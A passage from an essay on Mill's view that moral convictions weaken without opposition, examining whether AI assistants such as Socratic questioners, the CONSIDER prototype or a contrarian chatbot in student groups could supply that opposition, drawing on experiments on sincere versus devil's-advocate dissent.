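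Few people today have had to answer a defender of slavery such as Carlyle or Fitzhugh. By Mill's reasoning, the conviction that slavery is wrong should therefore be fading, but it shows little sign of doing so. It has lasted for generations, but because hardly anyone attacks it, its persistence shows little about how well it would withstand an attack.

In 2014 the Islamic State group challenged the agreement that slavery is wrong. It enslaved thousands of Yazidi women and girls in Iraq and published a religious defence of doing so. More than 120 Muslim scholars had already condemned the revival of slavery in an open letter, arguing that universal consensus had abolished it. They treated the agreement itself as a reason, which Mill would have thought a poor substitute for the reasons behind it. Even so, the Islamic State persuaded very few Muslims that slavery was acceptable.

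Debate played a large part in creating the agreement that slavery is wrong. In 1792 the British Parliament received more than 500 petitions against the slave trade. In the American South, however, the law changed because slaveholders lost a war, before most of them had been persuaded that slavery was wrong.

Law can protect a moral view by removing people's reasons for attacking it. Nobody can now legally own slaves, so no class of owners has a fortune in slaves to protect or funds newspapers to defend slavery. But law is not enough where custom and interest still favor slavery. Mauritania abolished slavery in 1981 and made it a crime only in 2007, and people were still enslaved there after both dates.

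Institutions can pass a moral view from one generation to the next and can also reverse it. Baptists in the American South founded the Southern Baptist Convention in 1845 after a dispute over whether slaveholders could be missionaries. In 1995 the Convention apologized for its defence of slavery. Children in its churches would have learned in the 1850s that slavery was acceptable and in the 1990s that it was wrong, perhaps without debating the question in either period.

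Memory and emotion come closer to doing what Mill wanted from discussion. A student who reads Frederick Douglass's account of his life as a slave learns what the word "slavery" means, perhaps better than someone who has only won a debate about it. Descendants of enslaved people may know it from family stories. Anyone horrified by such an account would probably still believe slavery was wrong after losing an argument to Fitzhugh, much as students went on condemning incest after an interviewer had rejected their reasons.

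These supports work less well when people have to decide what else the principle rules out. The amendment that ended American slavery in 1865 allows involuntary servitude as a punishment for crime, and many state constitutions made the same exception. In November 2024, Nevada voters removed their state's exception by about 61 to 39 percent, while California voters kept theirs by about 53 to 47. Nevada's ballot question mentioned slavery, while California's mentioned only involuntary servitude.

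The states differ in other ways, and a person can oppose slavery while believing that prisoners should work. But if the wording did matter, some voters reacted to a word they had learned to condemn without asking whether forced prison labor resembled slavery. Law, memory and horror had kept their conviction that slavery is wrong strong, but they would still have needed an argument about prisons to know how to apply it.

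### Why collapses make poor evidence

People remember moral agreements that ended in a repeal, a referendum or a revolution. Most people have long thought it wrong to rob graves, but historians don't write about that agreement because there is no comparable event to date.

Studying only the moral views that collapsed can make shallow agreement look more fragile than it is. Suppose a society shares 1,000 moral views, of which people understand 100 well and 900 poorly. Over a century, 5 percent of each kind collapse, so shallowness makes no difference to whether a view survives. A historian who studied only the 50 collapses would find 5 well-understood views and 45 poorly understood ones. Because 90 percent of the failed views were shallow, the historian might conclude that shallowness had caused them to fail. To discover that both kinds failed at the same rate, the historian would also have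 to count the 950 views that survived.

A second difficulty is that people often infer from a view's collapse that it was shallow. Kuran describes a similar mistake about revolutions. Alexis de Tocqueville called the French Revolution inevitable, although he had found that Louis XVI had no idea it was coming. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland weeks before the Tsar fell in 1917, predicted that his generation would die before the revolution came. Kuran argues that a revolution exposes so many hidden conflicts that a writer can fit almost any theory to it afterwards.

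People can explain moral change in hindsight in the same way. After the 2018 vote, it was easy to say that Irish Catholics had never understood their Church's teaching on abortion, but one could as easily have said after the 1983 vote that the teaching had deep roots. Testing Mill's prediction would require a record, made before the change, of what reasons people could give and which objections they could answer. The East German surveys predate the change, but the published figures measure how strongly apprentices identified with a doctrine, not whether they could defend it.

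None of these societies took its moral views from a common adviser that answers questions on demand. The Irish Church in the 1970s came nearest, since nine in ten people heard from it every week. But a priest gave the same sermon to a whole congregation, and a parishioner who lost an argument about divorce might wait until Sunday for help, if they were willing to ask at all, whereas a person today can ask an AI assistant for a reply during the conversation. Nobody can tell from Irish history how long a view would last if its holders could get a new defence every time someone attacked it.

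## Whether AI can supply the opposition that Mill wanted

An assistant that can defend a person's view on request can also attack it. Mill wanted teachers to provide this kind of opposition when a truth has no opponents left. In *On Liberty*, he called for "some contrivance" that would confront the learner with the difficulties of that truth as forcefully as "a dissentient champion, eager for his conversion" would.

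Mill thought that teachers had once had two methods for making students face challenges to their opinions. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates questions people who have picked up commonplace opinions until they realize that they don't know what they mean by them. This only refutes people, but Mill valued it because someone who discovers their own ignorance can start to look for a belief with grounds. In medieval universities, students argued for and against a thesis in formal disputations, so they had to understand the opposite opinion as well as their own. Mill rated these disputations lower because the students took their premises from authority, but he saw nothing in the education of his day that replaced either method. He wrote that nothing compels a person who learns only from teachers and books to hear both sides, and that the weakest part of anyone's case is usually the reply to opponents.

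### An assistant that asks questions

In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an AI assistant modelled on Socrates. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) describes the proposed assistant as one that would supply relevant facts, point out vague moral terms, contradictions and signs of bias, and ask questions such as "Why do you think this is the best reason?" It would leave the decision to the user and then suggest ways of carrying it out.

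Suppose the person whose brother wants help paying for his degree says that families should look after each other, but also that refusing is fine because the money is theirs. A Socratic assistant would ask how both can be true. To answer, the person would have to work out what relatives owe each other and when that duty ends. They might still refuse, but they would have a reason of their own for refusing.

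Landes and colleagues support the proposal and distinguish two kinds of adviser. An authority machine gives moral advice for users to follow, while an inspiration machine gives them something to think about. They compare the first to telling a friend that it is raining, which she has to take on trust, and the second to pointing at the window so that she sees for herself. They judge a moral adviser by what happens when people can no longer consult it. People who only followed its advice would be no better at moral decisions than before, but people who had learned to see the reasons would keep that ability.

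Questions can still lead everyone to the same view. The chatbot Teng and colleagues tested mostly asked questions and never stated its goal, yet people's ratings moved in the direction the researchers had chosen. If millions of people used Socratic assistants whose questions all favored autonomy, they could come to agree with each other while believing they had reached their views on their own.

A Socratic assistant of this kind also mainly tests whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Someone who consistently believes that adults owe their siblings nothing could easily pass without learning what the aunt believes or why.

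### A session with CONSIDER

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026), by William Hohnen-Ford and colleagues at the University of Oxford, describes CONSIDER, a prototype they designed to confront users with an opposing view. The prototype runs on Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and uses separate AI agents for different parts of the conversation.

The user first picks a topic from a fixed list that includes immigration, abortion and war, and narrows it to something concrete. Suppose she chooses immigration and says a government should not deport a family that has lived in the country illegally for ten years. One agent asks her to state her belief in her own words, describe the values behind it, and say how strongly she holds it. It then writes a summary for her to confirm or correct.

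A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of someone who disagrees with her. The profile lists the opponent's values, the commitments they would never give up, the claims they would make, and their main reason for rejecting her view. The opponent might believe, for example, that letting the family stay is unfair to people who waited years for a visa.

A third agent then argues with her from this profile. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues fix the profile in advance because a model that invented its position during the conversation might drift toward the user's wording and assumptions. The agent gives reasons, asks her to clarify hers, and tries to find out exactly where they differ. They may disagree about a fact, such as whether letting this family stay would encourage others to come illegally, or they may agree about that but disagree about a value, such as what the country owes to those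 who waited.

At the end, other agents list the points of agreement and disagreement, assess how readily the user admitted uncertainty, and rate how much considerations such as harm and fairness came up.

CONSIDER comes closer to the opponent Mill wanted than a list of pros and cons does, because the user has to deal with a coherent position and with replies to what she says. But Mill wanted an opponent who was trying to convert the learner. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues want users to understand their own values better, whether or not they change their minds. The team also tones down the challenge, because people already avoid these subjects for fear of hostility.

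The choice of topics is a bigger departure from Mill. CONSIDER covers questions that already divide people, and someone who opposes deporting the family knows that many others would deport them. A shallow consensus is most likely on questions that nobody disputes, and those would not be on the list. The same method would work for any opinion, but someone would first have to notice that the opinion was unchallenged.

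### Risks of a practice opponent

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues list seven risks. People might come to prefer arguing with an AI to arguing with each other, rely on it to form and maintain their moral beliefs, or treat the conversation as a contest to win. Hearing the other side might harden their opinions, and some might find it distressing. The tool might offer only a narrow range of opposing views, or encourage the idea that technology can fix social and political problems.

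The narrow range of views is especially serious when a population relies on a few assistants. Russo and colleagues found that models draw on a much smaller set of values than people do, and the opponents that models invent may be limited in the same way. Thousands of users could then practice against nearly the same opponent and all be unprepared for the objections it leaves out. Similarly, McGuire's refutations protected students much better against objections they had already met than against new ones.

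Mill admitted that free discussion often makes committed partisans more extreme, and thought that it mainly helps the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". CONSIDER has its user take part in the argument, where Mill expected less benefit. An assistant could instead argue both sides while the user watched. This would put the user in the bystander's position, but would give them no practice in answering objections.

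It is too early to say how serious these risks are, because the only reported trial of CONSIDER was a seminar in February 2026 with sixteen experts. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call for experiments on whether the tool helps people understand their own position and the opposing one. They also want longer studies of whether its users become more willing and able to discuss these subjects with other people.

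### A contrarian in the group

An experiment on a different system gives some idea of what an AI opponent can do. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) asked 217 university students how a self-driving car should behave if it could save ten pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger. The students could choose to have it swerve, stay on course or decide at random. They then discussed the question online for ten minutes in groups of three.

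Some groups had three students. In others, the third member was secretly OpenAI's GPT-5. It played either a supportive teammate, who was warm and looked for agreement, or a contrarian, who questioned ideas and raised alternatives.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the contrarian modestly broadened the moral considerations that students raised, particularly care for others. They measured this by counting words associated with different moral concerns. Words about care made up 8.25 percent of what students wrote with the contrarian and 7.84 percent in the human-only groups. The statistically significant result was an increase in words about care relative to words about authority, partly because students used fewer words about authority. Care was already by far the most common concern, so it is doubtful that this counts as broadening.

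The contrarian did not improve the students' reasoning either. Students gave a reason or a qualification for 76 percent of their claims in human-only groups and 77 percent in groups with the contrarian. The supportive teammate significantly raised the figure, to 86 percent. If Mill was right that opposition makes people learn the reasons for their opinions, the contrarian should have had the advantage. Strangers with ten minutes to talk may explain themselves more fully to someone friendly.

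About one student in five changed their decision after the discussion. The researchers estimated the probability of a change at 30 percent in groups with the contrarian and 17 percent in human-only groups, but so few students changed their decision that the difference could easily be due to chance.

This was a weak test of Mill's idea. The students had probably not held their opinions about self-driving cars for long, and nobody checked later whether they could answer an objection. The contrarian's job was also to question whatever the others said, whereas Mill wanted an opponent with their own position to defend.

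### Opponents who mean it

Fewer than a quarter of the students who argued with the contrarian realized it was an AI. Most of them presumably thought its objections were another student's real opinions. But someone who opens an app to practice arguing knows nobody on the other side holds the opposing view, so the app cannot supply the sincere opponents Mill preferred.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether sincerity matters when the arguments stay the same. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes a study in which groups of four discussed how much to compensate an injured person for pain and suffering. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the researchers could script everything each participant read from the others. All the participants favored low compensation. In some groups, one supposed member argued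 for a high amount. Participants believed either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

The participants then wrote down their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate using exactly the same arguments wrote more thoughts supporting their original position.

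In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups discussed a management problem with either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate. In some of the groups with a devil's advocate, participants knew that she agreed with the position she had to argue. In others, they knew that she disagreed with it or did not know what she thought. Afterwards, participants suggested as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. The devil's advocate made no significant difference, even when participants knew that she believed what she was arguing.

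That last result is a problem for any AI opponent. If dissent loses its effect when a real believer is asked to play a part, an AI that argues a position because a user or developer asked it to has little chance of producing that effect. Nemeth suggests that role-playing lacks the courage of real dissent, and that people respond differently to a role-player because they can't persuade one to change position. Both explanations apply to an AI opponent, since it risks nothing by disagreeing and a user who wins the argument hasn't changed anybody's mind.

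Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues found a similar difference in an experiment, reported in 2002, with 201 employees and managers who worked in groups of three. The groups tended to look for information that supported the option they already preferred. Members who really disagreed reduced this bias more than an appointed devil's advocate did.

Nemeth's experiments, however, tested whether dissent leads people to think more widely and creatively, while Mill wanted people to understand a true opinion. Participants who responded to a devil's advocate by thinking of arguments for their own side may have been doing part of what Mill wanted, but they probably did not feel the full force of the objections, which he also thought necessary.

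Mill allowed for an imagined devil's advocate where no real opponent exists. He also admired disputations, in which a student might attack a thesis he believed. So he would probably have accepted an AI opponent as a second-best when no one who held the opposing view was available.

Landes and colleagues offer another defence of insincere objections. They imagine a biologist, Sonja, whose colleague jokes, every time he sees her, that she has messed up the statistics in her paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. She did not need to trust him or think he was serious, because she could check the statistics herself. Similarly, someone who reads an AI's objection can judge whether it is good without asking whether anybody believes it.

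But Sonja has to take the remark seriously enough to check. In a second version of the story, the colleague makes a similar joke, Sonja laughs, and the mistake stays in the paper. When another colleague, who knows statistics well, asks the same question in earnest, Sonja has a reason to check. Landes and colleagues conclude that an inspiration machine has to seem worth listening to without seeming like an authority. In Nemeth's experiments, people who knew that an objection was part of a role may have reacted as Sonja did to the joke.

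Hiding that the opponent is an AI might make its objections seem sincere, as in the self-driving car experiment. But it would deceive people about whom they were talking to, and Jin and colleagues themselves say that classrooms would need transparency and informed consent.

An assistant could also direct people to opponents who sincerely hold the opposing view. It could suggest that the person with the brother ask the aunt why she thinks refusing is shameful, or show them essays by people who agree with her. Those writers believed what they wrote, although an essay can't respond to a reader's objections as the aunt could.

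People can also argue the opposing side themselves. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Schlitz about an investment firm that has its staff spend several days writing a memo against each decision to buy a stock and then answer questions about the memo. She considers this about as close as an organization can get to having a real dissenter without actually having one. Mill praised Cicero for similarly studying his adversary's case at least as hard as his own. An assistant could ask a user to write the aunt's side of the argument and then point out what she would say was missing. The user would know it was an exercise but would still have to think of the reasons.

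### Whether discussion weakens conviction

Even a perfect opponent might do harm. In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), a book-length attack on Mill's political ideas, the English lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen argued that constant discussion can weaken people's convictions instead of keeping them alive. He thought that people take a doctrine to heart when it interests them and seems to make sense of their own experience, whether or not they have heard anyone debate it.

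The inoculation experiments give Stephen some support, because reading about objections left students slightly less convinced at first. But it also helped them withstand the later attack.

Mill replied that hearing objections need not make people hesitate. He thought that a person who has sought out every objection to an opinion, and can answer them all, has the only stable basis for relying on it. This explains why such a person is entitled to be confident, but Stephen was concerned with how strongly people feel. Suppose a family has to decide at once whether to hide a refugee from the police. Someone who has spent years considering both sides of the duty to obey the law may have better grounds for opening the door, and still be slower to open it than a neighbor who never doubted that one helps a person in danger.

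### Questions that perhaps should stay closed

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that people should not treat some moral questions as open. Her 1958 essay *Modern Moral Philosophy* contrasts two kinds of wrong. According to *Are There Any Intrinsically Unjust Acts?*, she thought that using someone's property without permission is typically unjust but can be justified, for example when blowing up a machine would divert a flood. But she thought that having a court execute an innocent person is always unjust. She did not want to argue with anyone who thought in advance that such an execution might be an option, because they showed "a corrupt mind".

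She objected to people who would consider doing a terrible thing if the results seemed good enough, but she was not asking philosophers to protect conventional opinion. Forma de Vida's *Two Cases of Moral Corruption* contrasts the remark with her complaint, a year earlier, that Oxford moral philosophy flattered the spirit of the time when it should have challenged it.

One answer to Anscombe is that a person can study an argument without treating its conclusion as an option. A law student might learn how officials could defend executing an innocent man to prevent a riot, without ever thinking they should do it. Knowing the argument might help the student recognize it later, when a frightened official uses it. Mill accepted that people could feel sure of a moral doctrine, and objected only to their deciding the question for others without letting them hear the other side.

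That does not fully answer Anscombe's concern. If an assistant argued for executing the innocent as readily as for raising bus fares, its users might gradually come to see both as ordinary questions with some merit on each side. Developers can avoid this by treating some questions as settled, as OpenAI does with slavery and genocide.

They could also close the wrong ones. Mill warned that people make their worst mistakes when they condemn an opinion as immoral, and gave the example of the Athenians, who executed Socrates for corrupting the young. But an assistant that refuses to argue for slavery doesn't silence anyone as the Athenians silenced Socrates, since people can still read proslavery writers such as George Fitzhugh.

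### Losing a true view to a good argument

People who are right will lose arguments more often against a better opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI persuaders that changed many people's minds, though most of the effect had faded months later. A tool that argued as strongly as possible against true moral views would probably persuade some of its users to give them up, at least for a while.

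A designer could reduce this danger by following each objection with a good reply, as in inoculation. But Mill distrusted objections presented with their refutations. An opponent too weak to threaten a true belief may also be too weak to teach people much about it, but the kind Mill wanted may persuade them that the belief is false.

An assistant might help by pressing an objection as hard as possible, giving the user time to answer it, and only then presenting the best reply it could find. The user would have to work on the objection but would not be left without a reply. Researchers could compare this with giving the reply immediately, and see which group kept its true views and could still defend them a month later.

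### Who would choose to use it

Most people who ask an assistant whether to help a brother pay for his degree want an answer, and perhaps some reassurance, rather than an argument. Landes and colleagues admit that thinking through moral questions is tiring, that having one's inconsistencies pointed out can be infuriating, and that people expect AI assistants to make choices easier. Mill noticed that people who have settled into a creed don't listen to arguments against it if they can help it.

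A separate debating app would therefore attract people who already enjoy debate or suspect they might be wrong. Those who take a shared opinion for granted would have no reason to download it. An app may still suit some people who are curious about the other side but afraid to ask. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite research in which people feared judgment less when talking to a chatbot than to a person.

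Hohnen-Ford and colleagues suggest reaching everyone else by building the method into ordinary assistants. When a user brought up a contested moral topic, the assistant would switch to a more structured discussion instead of agreeing. But many users would find this irritating, and a company whose assistant argued with its customers might lose them to a rival. Users could turn the feature off, and those most comfortable with their opinions would probably be the first to do so. The feature would also fail to start when the assistant did not recognize a topic as contested, which is where a shallow consensus would be hardest to notice.

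An AI opponent that only some people use could still help the rest. If a few people in each family or workplace had learned the case for and against a common view, others would hear it in conversation from someone they could question. This benefit depends on the users talking to other people. If they find the AI a more pleasant opponent and stop arguing with their relatives, the people around them will hear less disagreement than before.

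Mill asked teachers to find a substitute for real opponents. A school, unlike an app, can require a student to defend an opinion against an AI opponent and then against a classmate who disagrees. Most adults who ask an AI assistant for moral advice have no teacher to set them that exercise.
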